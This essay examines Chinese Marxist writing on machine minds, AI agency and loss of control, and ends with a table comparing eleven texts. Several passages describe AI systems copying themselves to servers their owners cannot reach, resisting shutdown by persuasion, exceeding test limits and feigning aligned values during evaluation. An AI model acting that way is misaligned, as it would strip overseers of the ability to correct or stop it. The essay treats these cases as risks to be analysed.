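Chinese Marxists inherited this dispute from the Soviet Union, where it began with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1943 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues had described purposeful behaviour in terms of feedback. An anti-aircraft missile that corrects its course by comparing it with the target's position has a purpose in this sense, whether or not it has a mind.

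Soviet critics in the early 1950s called cybernetics a bourgeois pseudoscience. According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, they accused it of two opposite errors. They called it idealist because Wiener had said that information was neither matter nor energy, and mechanistic because it reduced the brain to connections and signals.

The state still wanted computers, and by the end of the decade cybernetics was respectable. Kirtchik (2023), in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, describes the compromise that philosophers and engineers eventually reached, which was that computers were tools to think with but did not themselves think. They argued mainly that machines could only rearrange what people had created, and that human thought came from the social life of many generations, not from the chemistry of a brain.

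A 1961 story by the engineer Anatoly Dneprov dramatised the Soviet view. In it, 1,400 young mathematicians sit in a stadium and pass ones and zeros to each other for hours, according to fixed rules. Afterwards they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. The organiser concludes that, since none of them knew what they were doing, a computer that does the same thing does not think. The American philosopher John Searle made a very similar argument famous in 1980. Both arguments challenge the idea that computers understand what they are doing, but not their ability to do it, since the stadium did translate the sentence.

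In China the dispute affected the name of the field. Zhang Ruiying (2024) reports in *Integrating Humans with Machines* that a Soviet philosophical dictionary, published in Chinese in 1955, condemned cybernetics under the name 大脑机械论, "brain mechanism theory". When two journal editors wanted to translate a more favourable Soviet article, they consulted Gong Yuzhi, who worked on science in the Party's propaganda department. They settled on 控制论, "theory of control", which is still the Chinese word. The new name suggested factory automation and dropped the comparison between brains and machines that had been central for Wiener.

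Soviet scholars argued about thinking machines at a Moscow conference in June 1962, and a Chinese psychologist translated a report of it the following year. Some speakers held that one could consider a machine conscious if it behaved as people do. Their opponents replied that consciousness was "the product of the social relations of labor". The 2026 article on moral subjects rests on an argument that has been available to Chinese readers for more than sixty years. In December 1963 Xinhua's internal bulletin reported on the Soviet debates, and Mao rejected the idea that machines could think. Zhang Ruiying notes that Mao also criticised people who doubted that machines could think but wanted more research on how machines and humans might live together, calling them "reconciliationists".

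A few weeks before that bulletin, Xiong Maosheng of Sun Yat-sen University's philosophy department completed a longer treatment, *围绕“机器能否思维”的思想斗争* ("The Ideological Struggle over Whether Machines Can Think"). Xiong distinguishes five forms of motion of matter, from mechanical through physical, chemical and biological to social, and argues that the higher forms cannot be reduced to the lower. In Xiong's view, a computer extends the brain as a telescope extends the eye, and can no more think by itself than a telescope can see by itself.

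Xiong also faces the awkward objection that better computers might become conscious. Some computers could already perform operations that no program had directly specified, and dialectical materialists believe that enough quantitative change produces something qualitatively new. Xiong answers that such a leap requires the right conditions, which a lifeless machine does not have. That answer was reasonable in 1963, but Xiong adds that machines will never develop into anything like a brain, and gives no reason beyond the long evolution that produced the brains we know.

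Xiong then attributes the opposing view to the class position of those who hold it. Capitalists, Xiong argues, treat workers and machines as interchangeable and like the idea of a workforce that never strikes, while Western intellectuals predict a robot uprising because they sense that their own society is dying. Even if this explained why people believe in thinking machines, it would not show that they are wrong.

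The university's journal published the essay in 1975, after Xiong's death. An editors' note named Soviet "revisionists" among the main promoters of the theory that the human brain was losing its value. By then China and the Soviet Union had been enemies for years. The charge hardly fits the Soviet researchers Kirtchik describes, most of whom also denied that computers could think.

Discussion of the subject became more open after Mao's death. *AI in China*, by Cao, Zhao and colleagues, reports 2,161 AI-related papers in China's main academic database up to 1990. In a sample of about 400 papers from 1958 to 1985, "epistemology" occurred 11 times and 认识主体, the knowing subject, five times. Some authors were evidently asking again who or what could know something, but far more wrote about computers and automation.

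The philosophical denial of machine minds did little to hold back the engineers. Qian Xuesen, who led China's missile programme, set up the country's first cybernetics laboratory in 1962, as Wang Hongzhe recounts in *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics*. In 1986 Germogen Pospelov told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that AI in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist", while asking it to set up a council for AI. He and his colleagues hoped computers would help manage an economy too complex for its planners, and they did not think a machine needed a mind to do that.

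### If mind is organised matter

Engels called mind the highest product of matter. If that is right, a brain has no immaterial ingredient that a computer must lack, and whether a computer could have a mind depends on whether its material could be organised in the same way. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov argued similarly in a 1961 lecture that a system of very many elements, each doing only arithmetic, could acquire "qualitatively new properties". He was sceptical about the computers of his day, but he objected to people who hid behind the claim that there was no dialectic in a machine.

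The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov thought intelligence belonged to the joint activity of generations, so an engineer who copied a single brain would not have copied intelligence. He saw the problem of man and machine as a problem of the relations between people, which machines mediate.

Philosophers in China have since made Kolmogorov's case more systematically. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, start from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, as pain makes someone pull her hand from a stove. If something other than nerve cells could play the same role, a machine could have the state too. They conclude that AI could in principle have features of consciousness, although they do not think that systems like ChatGPT can lead to general intelligence. A materialist can reject functionalism and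 insist that consciousness needs living tissue, but that is an additional claim about biology that does not follow from materialism alone.

How much Ilyenkov's reply proves depends on whether consciousness requires a particular origin. Insulin does not. People with diabetes once relied on insulin from pigs and cattle, and the insulin that bacteria now make works just as well. A banknote does, because it is money only if the right institution issued it, and even a perfect copy is a forgery. If consciousness is like insulin, its origin in human labour does not settle whether machines could have it, but if it is like a banknote, a machine could match the brain in every internal detail and still lack it.

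Promises and debts clearly depend on social relations, and so does responsibility, at least in part. Pain seems not to, because a sheepdog with a broken leg is in pain without belonging to any relations of production. Marxists can reply that they mean human self-awareness, which includes language and a sense of one's place among others. The argument from practice may then hold for self-awareness, but it leaves open whether a machine could feel anything.

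Language models complicate Ilyenkov's reply. If intelligence lies in what generations of people have done and said together, a model that has learned from their writing has far more of it to draw on than the calculating machines of 1966 had. A Marxist could answer that the model has only the products of that activity and takes no part in it. This answer works for a model that stops changing after training, but less well for one that keeps learning from its users, where, as Xiao Feng argues, the line between objectified and living labour begins to blur.

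### Yang Qingfeng on the break between tool and agent

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University, thinks it is a mistake to see AI as a tool that simply keeps improving. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity View of AI"), published in the Academy's journal *Social Sciences in China*, Yang (2025) compares AI's development to a rock that has cracked but not yet split, with one of the cracks between tools and agents.

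One example is RT-2, a robot control model from Google DeepMind that can work out which nearby object would do as an improvised hammer. Marx, who quoted Benjamin Franklin's description of man as a tool-making animal, might have found this interesting. Yang Qingfeng sees in it a degree of subjecthood, and even a step towards machine consciousness. But the robot looks for a hammer because someone has asked for one, and its ability to choose a suitable object is evidence only that it can pursue a goal. Yang Qingfeng is mistaken to infer a mind from this skill, though the more common mistake is to assume that a machine without a mind must lack the skill too.

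Elsewhere the article more carefully describes "functional quasi-subjectivity" as a compromise for scientists who see subject-like behaviour in AI but do not want to call it conscious. Zheng and Dong (2026), in *The subjectivity dilemma of digital labor in the age of artificial intelligence*, write similarly of AI's "quasi-subjectivity traits", though they work at a school of Marxism and worry mainly about how these traits affect workers.

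Yang Qingfeng also points out that people mistake "AI plays an assisting role" for a description, when it is a statement about how things ought to be. Wen Ping's essay has this problem. Yang Qingfeng then imagines someone trying to switch off a superintelligence that had become a new agent. It might freeze, copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of it, and unlike a broken tool, it would be owed an explanation. Yang Qingfeng presents this as speculation and does not try to prove that such a system is possible.

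In *Intelligent Enhancement Tools and the construction of New Production Relations* (2025), Yang Qingfeng argues that Marx's relations of production remain relations between people if AI is a tool, but have to change if it is an agent. On Yang's account, the worker then becomes a hybrid of human and machine, the object of labour shifts from the material to the virtual, and tools either merge with the human subject or replace it.

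That may go too far, because relations of production include several things that can change separately. The pump-buying agent owns nothing and receives none of the product, but it directs some of the work, since its choice decides which factory makes pumps this week. An orthodox Marxist would say that the water company directs the work through the agent, which is fair as long as someone at the company knows what the agent is doing and could overrule it. So AI can take over part of one relation of production without being a subject or changing who owns what.

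Yang Qingfeng draws more on Heidegger and Kierkegaard than on Marx. The *Social Sciences in China* article therefore shows that a leading official journal will publish the idea of AI as a new agent, but not that a Marxist could reach that idea from Marxist premises. Wang Xingfu, who works on contemporary Marxism at Fudan, provides better evidence that a Marxist could. In a 2025 round-table contribution, Wang quotes Marx's remark that one form of production in a society colours all the others, and gives AI this role today. Wang then divides the AI era into stages by how closely people and machines work together and how autonomous AI has become, which makes autonomy a matter of degree.

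### Huang's "production proxies"

Huang Zaisheng is probably the orthodox author who takes AI agents most seriously. Huang's 2024 article, *Large Model Production and the Contemporary Interpretation of Marx's Labor Theory of Value*, appeared on the Academy's Marxism Research Network and has an unofficial English translation. It describes an agent as a system built around a language model, with a memory that stores what has happened, a planning component that keeps it "goal-oriented", and tools that let it act. Huang expects agents to become more autonomous and thinks their interactions with people and each other may produce a kind of "sociality". If they do, it will become harder to say that AI stands outside social relations.

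Huang then examines three views of what such machines are. Lohmann's theory of interpretive machines treats them as essentially the same as industrial machinery, a view Huang considers too conservative about the technology. Others see agents as a new kind of labourer that might one day work for a wage and buy what it needs. Huang replies that capitalism could then continue forever without people, and that this view forces machines into categories that describe relations between human beings.

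The third view comes from the American philosopher George Caffentzis, who argued that human labour creates value because people can refuse to work, which no machine can do. The argument is ingenious because it would hold even if machines learned every human skill. Chatbots do decline some requests, but mostly because their developers trained them to, whereas a striker refuses against her employer's wishes. Huang objects that Caffentzis considers refusal apart from particular social relations, and that the ability to refuse work is of little use to someone nobody wants to hire.

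Huang concludes that agents are "production proxies under human supervision", partly because they predict probabilities, while intuition, innovation and emotional decisions still belong to people. Advances in AI could make these claims out of date. Huang's main reason is economic. However far agents develop, they remain part of constant capital, Marx's term for the money owners spend on machines and materials. This would be true even of an agent that surpassed people at everything, as long as somebody owned it.

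"Under human supervision" is a different sort of claim, because it is true only while someone is supervising. "Proxy" also implies more independence than Huang may intend, since a proxy acts for someone else, often with considerable discretion. Company managers, for example, are proxies for the shareholders but sometimes pursue their own aims.

### How far the argument from practice reaches

The argument from practice is strongest when applied to social practice, where it is close to a definition. The pump-buying agent is not a subject, because it gets its purpose from the water company and takes part in shared work only as the company's property. It plans before it acts, as Marx's architect does, but so far it has no life outside the job that could give it other purposes. If agents one day held property and formed lasting purposes among themselves, Marxists would have to reconsider whether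 they are subjects, since the Marxist premise describes AI's present place in society.

The argument also gives good grounds for denying that AI is responsible for what it does, because holding someone responsible is a social practice. It is convincing about consciousness only to those who already believe that experience is entirely social.

The argument that AI is objectified human labour does not address whether an AI agent pursues goals. A homing torpedo is also objectified labour, and it still turns when the ship turns. One can test whether an agent pursues a goal by putting something in its way and seeing whether it finds another route. We cannot predict the result from the history of human labour. Marx wrote in his second thesis on Feuerbach that people must prove the truth of their thinking in practice, and that a dispute about it apart from practice is purely scholastic. Applied to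 AI agents, this would mean testing them.

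## Do Marxist premises lead Chinese theorists to discount loss of control?

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. If the water company's agent kept ordering pumps after managers told it to stop, and had copied itself to a server they could not reach, the company would have lost control of it, whether or not the agent was conscious or counted as a subject. Theorists discount this risk if they give it less weight than the evidence supports, but not if they examine it and find good reasons to think it small.

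A Marxist might discount loss of control on the grounds that AI is only a tool, that harm comes only from social relations, or that history tends toward progress. Each belief has some basis in Marx, but they have different implications.

### If AI is only a tool

In *自动社会机械大脑* ("The Automatic Social Mechanical Brain"), Liu Fangxi (2025) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences compares three instruments of intelligence. A person's brain produces intelligence by itself, but that intelligence belongs to one individual. Writing and other symbols hold the intelligence of a whole society but produce none by themselves. A computer holds social intelligence and generates it automatically. Liu concludes that machine intelligence is still human intelligence in a social form, and that mistaking it for a non-human force is a kind of idealism. This is a serious charge among Marxists, because idealists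 explain the world by spirit or ideas instead of material life.

Liu may well be right about where a machine's intelligence comes from. But if a computer generates intelligence automatically, people may not know what it will produce next, so whether they can control it is still an open question.

People may not be able to control something they made. Marx remarked in *Capital* that farm animals are the products of many generations of human labour. In the 1950s a Brazilian geneticist imported African queen bees to breed a better honey producer. The breeding programme was entirely human work, but nobody could recover the bees after 26 swarms escaped in 1957, and their aggressive hybrid descendants had reached Texas by 1990.

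If a tool is defined as something that stays under its user's control, a tool can never escape, but we would still have to find out whether a given AI system is a tool. Wang Shuixing similarly writes in his 2021 article on value that whether AI can surpass human intelligence depends on how people define "human intelligence". If the term covers everything people can do with their machines, AI will never surpass it, but a water company that has lost control of its AI agent still won't be able to stop the agent.

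So the tool premise does not logically imply that loss of control is unlikely. Theorists make this inference out of habit, understandably, because they have read a great deal about machines such as looms that stop when someone disconnects the power.

### If harm comes only from social relations

Yuan traces AI's dangers to how people use it, and ultimately to the mode of production. Liu Haijun draws on *Capital* and its drafts to argue that AI greatly strengthens people's position as subjects, but that capitalists use it to compete for profit and so leave humanity enslaved by things. Liu thinks only public ownership can end this enslavement.

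If harm came only from social relations, it would make sense to discount loss of control. A machine could not be dangerous in its own right, and a society with the right relations would have little to fear from it. But Marxists have good reasons to reject the premise that social relations are the only source of harm.

Engels rejected this view in his 1872 essay *On Authority*. He thought that the machinery of a cotton mill determined its workers' hours whoever owned the mill, and called this "a veritable despotism independent of all social organisation". The Soviet state owned the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Secrecy and pressure from above help to explain why the operators were running a badly designed reactor in a dangerous condition. But when they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods made the power surge. A full explanation of the disaster has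 to include the physics as well as the social relations.

A weaker premise, that social relations strongly influence what a technology does, gives Marxists a reason to worry more. Marx thought competition forced capitalists to act in ways they might not choose. An AI company that doubts whether its model is safe may release it anyway because its rivals are about to release theirs. The *Communist Manifesto* compares bourgeois society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has called up. Someone who takes this seriously should be readier than a liberal economist to expect companies to lose control of AI, including Chinese companies that compete for the same customers.

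### If history tends forward

In his 1859 preface, Marx wrote that humanity sets itself only tasks it can solve, because a problem arises only when the conditions for solving it exist or are at least forming. Applied to AI, this idea is comforting because it implies that if people have begun to worry about controlling AI, a solution is on its way. But Marx was writing about social orders, which can take centuries to replace one another, and a solution that is still forming may come too late to avert a particular danger.

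Wang Ke relies more heavily on history. In the 2021 article on the "two inevitabilities", Wang argues that the arrival of AI cannot falsify the theory that the bourgeoisie will fall and the proletariat will win. If that victory is inevitable, AI cannot wipe people out before it happens. Here, discounting the risk does follow logically from the premise, but the premise is a prophecy of proletarian victory. Wang also wants scholars to use modern technology to confirm the classical theory, which leaves little room for the technology to count as evidence against it.

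Marx and Engels were less certain elsewhere. The *Manifesto*, which contains the prophecy, also says that past class struggles ended either in a new society or in "the common ruin of the contending classes". Engels expected humanity to die out eventually as the sun cooled. A Marxist can therefore treat progress as a tendency that people may fail to continue, but past progress doesn't guarantee that they will survive a particular danger.

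### Wang Shuixing on the end of humanity

The best evidence that Marxist premises lead theorists to discount loss of control is a passage in Wang Shuixing's 2022 article on human essence. He argues that people who can create AI can certainly create suitable institutions to govern it, that the general trend of history is forward, and that AI will not bring history to an end. He concludes that "in this sense" four risks are "counterfactual": the end of humanity, the useless class, absolute unemployment and the singularity, the supposed point at which AI improves itself too quickly for people to keep up.

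Nearby passages show traces of the tool premise and the social premise. Wang believes that AI may come to resemble people without limit but will never be social or become a subject. He also writes that AI will put an end to capitalist wage labour, not to humanity. He calls confidence in people's ability to regulate whatever they invent "the attitude a historical materialist should have", so he himself presents his Marxism as a source of that confidence.

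But inventing a technology and governing it are different skills. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, although doctors warned that lead was poisonous, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Wang could say that suitable institutions eventually arrived. But leaded petrol harmed people gradually, so governments had time to correct their mistake. They might not get a second attempt with an AI system that nobody could stop. Historical materialism gives a reason to expect delay, since Marx thought that institutions tend to lag behind productive forces.

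Wang's footnote to the word "counterfactual" cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), Giddens observed that the greatest dangers are the most counterfactual, because only a catastrophe could show for certain that they were real. He used this to explain why people find it hard to think clearly about nuclear war, and he took such dangers very seriously. Wang might mean only that these things have not happened. But he also denies that AI will end human history, which doesn't follow from the fact that it hasn't yet.

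Wang lists extinction alongside unemployment, although governments can remedy only unemployment. He is more cautious elsewhere in the article, where he says it is useful to remain in awe of technology and wants people to govern AI actively. In a footnote near the end, he quotes the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose main short-term worry is that people will give AI too much autonomy before they understand its weaknesses. Doing so could lead to a loss of control without a singularity, but Wang does not revisit his earlier verdict.

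### Two Marxists who take the danger more seriously

In her 2026 article on Marx's machine system, Wang Yaqi asks readers to imagine an AI that forms new knowledge by learning from other models and gains self-awareness while carrying out orders. It might then surpass and control people, which she calls the greatest threat AI poses to humanity. She thinks people who fear AI's development worry less about losing their jobs than about AI escaping control and turning on them. They fear this, she says, mainly because nobody can see how the system's knowledge grows.

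Her article recommends returning to Marx's account of machinery, but she also concedes that we cannot work out what AI is like directly from it, because the two are very different. Soon afterwards, she concludes that institutions are the crux of the problem and calls talk of silicon-based life replacing carbon-based life overstated. Between the concession and this conclusion, she gives no new evidence about AI and mostly presents Marx's criticism of capital.

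Wang Yaqi's remedies fit the warning better than the conclusion. She wants engineers to turn value alignment, the effort to make AI's aims match human values, into verifiable standards, and she wants to stop the development of AI that carries unacceptable risks. If the danger comes from a learning process that nobody can see into, good institutions can fund research into that process, but they cannot guarantee that the research will succeed.

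The Fudan Marxist Wang Xingfu is the clearest counterexample to the charge. His 2025 round-table contribution, *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Era"), warns that AI could destroy or completely enslave humanity. He takes the technical case from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who compares building AI to raising a tiger cub and says people must make sure it cannot kill them when it grows up. Hinton also finds it hard to imagine AI still accepting human control once it surpasses people in every ability.

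Wang then turns to the German Marxist Walter Benjamin. In Wang's paraphrase, a true historical materialist does not pursue continuous progress along an endless line, but is ready to bring time to a stop at any moment. Wang argues that technical progress is a relative good while human survival is an absolute demand, so people must set limits to AI if it is dangerous. He would rather improve the uses of existing AI than race towards superintelligence. He describes the dispute between those who want to accelerate AI and those who want to make it safe as, in a sense, one between capitalism and socialism, with socialists on the cautious side. Yuan, by contrast, expects socialism to remove the great risks.

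Wang adds that if people cannot agree on how to develop AI, aligning it with human values may fail even if it is technically possible. Engineers may overlook this political difficulty.

Wang's argument shows that historical materialism can support great concern about AI. It does not show that the concern is justified, because Benjamin explains how to respond to a danger, not how likely this one is. The argument also comes from a single essay that draws on the Western Marxist tradition. But Wang is not entirely alone in his concern, since Sun Weiping had described AI as an alien force in 2020.

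### Warnings in the Party's journals

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a security incident in which its models had gone beyond the limits of a test. *Qiushi*'s website soon published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?") by Zhong Yan (2026). Zhong explains that a machine can be dangerous without malice, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the planet into paper clips because making them is its only goal. Even if every instruction given to an AI is safe, it can combine thousands of small steps into a plan its designers never imagined.

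Zhong quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people will lose control of AI completely. Zhong then cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who consider the risk real, and criticises American policy for relying on the market and paying too little attention to safety. This criticism resembles the argument that harm comes from social relations, but the paper-clip mechanism would work just as well in a state laboratory.

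In November, *Qiushi* itself published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") by Qing Yuan (2026). Qing credits large models and autonomous agents with fostering new quality productive forces, and in the same sentence warns of new risks that cross borders. Qing also writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, AI could develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival.

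Qing writes that AI is unlike any existing technology and that there is no established practice for governing it that people could copy. This is nearly the opposite of Wang Shuixing's view that people will regulate AI because they have regulated their earlier inventions. Qing's warning about survival is only one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water systems and the gap between rich and poor countries. But it appeared in the Party's main theory journal, so it is important evidence of what the leadership will allow people to say.

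Neither Zhong nor Qing argues from Marx. Both rely on Xi, and Qing's clearest link with historical materialism is the phrase "new quality productive forces". Their texts show that people who use the Party's vocabulary can also warn about loss of control, but not that Marxist reasoning led them to do so. The two texts are also not fully independent. Both use almost identical words to call for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". This suggests that they are repeating a policy formula. The names Zhong and Qing may also be pen names.

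Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026) describe a quieter loss of control in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* ("Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment"). They use "reverse value alignment" to mean that people begin to adapt their values to AI's. It starts when a model deceptively appears to share human values during tests, and people accept the appearance because they want to use the model. People then rely on AI's judgement and learn to phrase their questions, and eventually their thoughts, in the way it handles best. In the last stage, AI's way of thinking becomes the standard for everyone.

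This can happen without any conflict between people and machines. Sun and Wang compare it to Hegel's story of the master and the slave, in which the master comes to depend on the slave's work. They trace the problem to three errors, one of which is the belief that technology is a neutral tool. As a remedy, they propose treating AI as a second subject alongside people, but limiting each system's lifespan, abilities, resources and influence. These limits seem useful whether or not AI is a subject.

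Their article relies mainly on Hegel, Heidegger and the French sociologist Bruno Latour, although it appeared in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, named after a work by Engels, and Sun works in a university's Party committee. Their description of "AI fetishism" borrows Marx's idea that people credit things with powers that come from social relations, but they do not use historical materialism to reach their conclusion.

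### Eleven texts compared

In the table, "strong" means that the author's main conclusions depend on Marxist arguments, and "slight" means that the author borrows a few Marxist terms.

| Author | Year | Kind of publication | Marxist premises | View of AI agency | View of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Weiping | 2020 | Academic journal | Strong | An alien force, though still immature | Technology is already beginning to rule people |
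| Yuan | 2021 | Academic journal | Strong | Fundamentally different from people | Socialism removes the great risks |
| Liu Haijun | 2021 | Academic journal | Strong | A means of competition | Private ownership enslaves people to things |
| Wang Shuixing | 2022 | Academic journal | Strong | Never a subject | "Counterfactual" |
| Liu Fangxi | 2025 | Academic journal | Strong | Automatic, but still human social intelligence | AI is not a non-human force |
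| Wang Xingfu | 2025 | Academic round table | Strong | Increasingly autonomous | Could mean extinction or enslavement |
| Wang Yaqi | 2026 | Academic journal | Strong | Autonomous, with some features of a subject | Possible, but institutions are the crux |
| Sun and Wang Jue | 2026 | Academic journal | Slight | A quasi-subject | People gradually hand over authority |
| Wen Ping | 2026 | Party theory journal | Moderate | A tool that could come to make decisions | Laws must keep AI a tool |
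| Zhong Yan | 2026 | Party journal's website | None stated | Pursues goals without malice | A real risk |
| Qing Yuan | 2026 | Party theory journal | Slight | Agents that keep improving themselves | Could threaten human survival |

These texts cover a range of views but are not a random sample, because most come from authors who had something to say about AI's power over people. Many Marxist articles on AI and labour probably never mention loss of control, which may be the most common way of discounting it.

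Four of the seven authors with strong Marxist premises place the danger of losing control outside AI or deny that it is a serious prospect. Wang Yaqi admits the danger but then moves on from it, while Sun Weiping and Wang Xingfu continue to address it. All four authors with weaker Marxist premises think people must act to keep control. This is roughly what we would expect if Marxist premises encouraged theorists to discount the danger. But three of the four who discount it wrote before ChatGPT, and all four authors with weaker premises wrote in 2026, so the difference could also be due to timing.

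Comparing authors who wrote at about the same time partly avoids this problem. In 2026, Wang Yaqi, Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue wrote for academic journals and had read about similar dangers. Wang Yaqi, the Marxist, located the danger in institutions, while Sun and Wang Jue located it in the relationship between people and AI. But in 2025 Liu Fangxi and Wang Xingfu both argued from Marx and reached very different conclusions. Marxist premises may make theorists more likely to discount loss of control, but clearly do not always lead them to do so.

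### Growth, politics and timing

Chinese officials want firms to adopt AI quickly, so a scholar who calls its dangers overstated is more useful to them than one who wants to stop it. This is probably not the main reason theorists discount loss of control, because Qing and Zhong, whose texts are the closest to the government, are among the most worried. The interest in growth shows more clearly in their recommendations. Zhong insists that people must never respond by refusing to develop or use AI, Qing wants to leave industry room to experiment, and neither proposes a pause.

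The Party also has political reasons to warn about AI that don't depend on Marxism. According to Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Elon Musk describing a meeting with Chinese officials in early 2023. Musk said he had told them that a superintelligence, not the Communist Party, would end up controlling China. The story is third-hand and does not show whether the officials believed him, but a party that intends to stay in power has reason to fear a machine that could take power from it.

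Warnings about AI can also serve Chinese diplomacy. Qing cites dangers that cross borders to argue for global governance, praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, set up in Shanghai in 2026, and criticises countries that restrict exports. In a speech that July, Xi had asked how people should get along with machines once machines "begin to think" and called for AI to remain safe and controllable. After that, a warning in *Qiushi* is politically safe and perhaps expected. The official warnings are therefore weaker evidence of what their writers believe, just as political caution makes reassuring articles weaker evidence.

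Timing explains part of Wang Shuixing's confidence. When he published in February 2022, few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation or carry out a long task. But the information he needed to take the danger seriously already existed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reports that around 2020 some leading Chinese scientists began to voice concern about the safety of advanced AI. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence and the technical measures needed to control it.

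Advances in AI have not changed every Marxist's mind either. Wang Shuixing still argued in a 2026 article that AI inevitably serves everyone's development in a socialist society. But that claim is about who benefits from AI, so he may have changed his view of extinction without saying so. The best test of the timing explanation would compare the same theorists' answers to the same question in 2022 and now.

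### Marxists abroad and non-Marxists in China

Marxists outside China can publish without a *Qiushi* editor's approval, so their work helps to separate the effect of the theory from the effect of Chinese politics. They also disagree with each other. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff treat AI as a new kind of machine that Marx could not have anticipated. Khreiche, reviewing the book, notes that one chapter seriously considers artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and the prospect of human beings as a surplus species.

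Dyer-Witheford and colleagues argue that AI could become capital's ultimate weapon. Unless a communist revolution prevents it, AI would make humanity obsolete or turn people into enhanced beings who work for wages until the end of the universe. They do not discount what AI might be able to do, but they attribute the danger to capital's control of it, so they see revolution as the solution. If the danger also comes from systems whose goals nobody can correct, a revolutionary government that took over the data centres would face it too.

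Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, goes further and rejects what he calls the "AI out of control" thesis. He argues that a few powerful people control AI and make their decisions undemocratically. He wants citizens to be able to direct AI's development or prevent it from the start. A doctoral student at a Chinese school of Marxism published a translation of his article in 2026. Cugurullo works in Ireland, so pressure from the Chinese government cannot explain his conclusion, and his argument is good evidence that the premise about social relations has an influence of its own. But a few companies can control who builds AI and still fail to control what it does, just as a chemical plant can explode even though its owners control it.

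Other Western leftists combine the two concerns. An article in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, which its author introduced online as *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, describes obedient artificial general intelligence as capitalists' ideal worker, because it needs no wages and will never join a union. It also says that most of the money goes into making AI more capable, autonomous and profitable. On this view, the search for profit leads companies to build systems that may be hard to control, so the left's criticism of capitalism gives it a reason to take the danger seriously.

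Chinese authors who do not argue from Marx often state the danger more plainly. In *人工智能生存性风险* ("Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence"), Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024) of Fudan University trace most existential risk from AI to goals that deviate from what people intended, and accept that AI might cause human extinction. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) argue that viewing AI as a tool is short-sighted and harmful because it leads people to overlook dangers that appear only when AI becomes powerful.

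Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke to *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, about superintelligence in January 2026. In English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says that superintelligence is not simply comparable to any earlier tool, and that even a small error in its goals could be catastrophic. He doubts that the current method of training models on human feedback will work for it. He advises that it is "better to slow down a bit", which goes further than anything Zhong or Qing recommends.

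These authors chose to write about risk, so we should expect them to be worried. Marxism is only one of several sources of optimism, and many people discount the danger without drawing on it. Wang Shuixing quotes the philosopher Hu Yilin as saying that what people fear AI will do to them is what people themselves have already done, which closely resembles LeCun's argument about projection. The functionalist philosophers Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun use evolutionary and game theory to argue that people and conscious machines could live together in harmony, though they also discuss the risks.

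### What outside analysts have argued

Foreign analysts have come close to arguing that Marxism makes Chinese thinkers discount loss of control, but their best-known criticisms address a slightly different problem. In *China's Civilizational AI Project*, Laruelle describes an attempt to combine historical materialism, Confucian harmony and Daoist cosmology in a single doctrine of government that treats information as a resource the Party can manage. Laruelle leaves open whether the project is plausible. An official who believed that the state could govern both nature and computer code might well underestimate an AI system that resisted control. But that error would come from overconfidence in the state, which has other sources besides historical materialism.

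Bitter Winter's *Magnifica Humanitas and Xi Jinping's Thought on AI* criticises a Chinese essay in which Marxism keeps AI on the "correct value orientation" and the Party remains the final judge of truth and ethics. It objects that the wrong people would control AI, whereas loss of control means that no one does. Even if a Party committee chose a model's values in detail, training could still produce different ones.

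Carnegie's research finds a significant shift in how both Chinese scientists and officials view AI safety, which counts against any general claim that China's elite ignores the danger. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of three leading researchers, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, on the grounds that such people influence policy and companies. But the people covered by these sources are mostly scientists and policy advisers, who can take AI risk seriously without asking whether it fits historical materialism. Their concern is little evidence of what the lecturers in schools of Marxism who teach the next generation of officials think.
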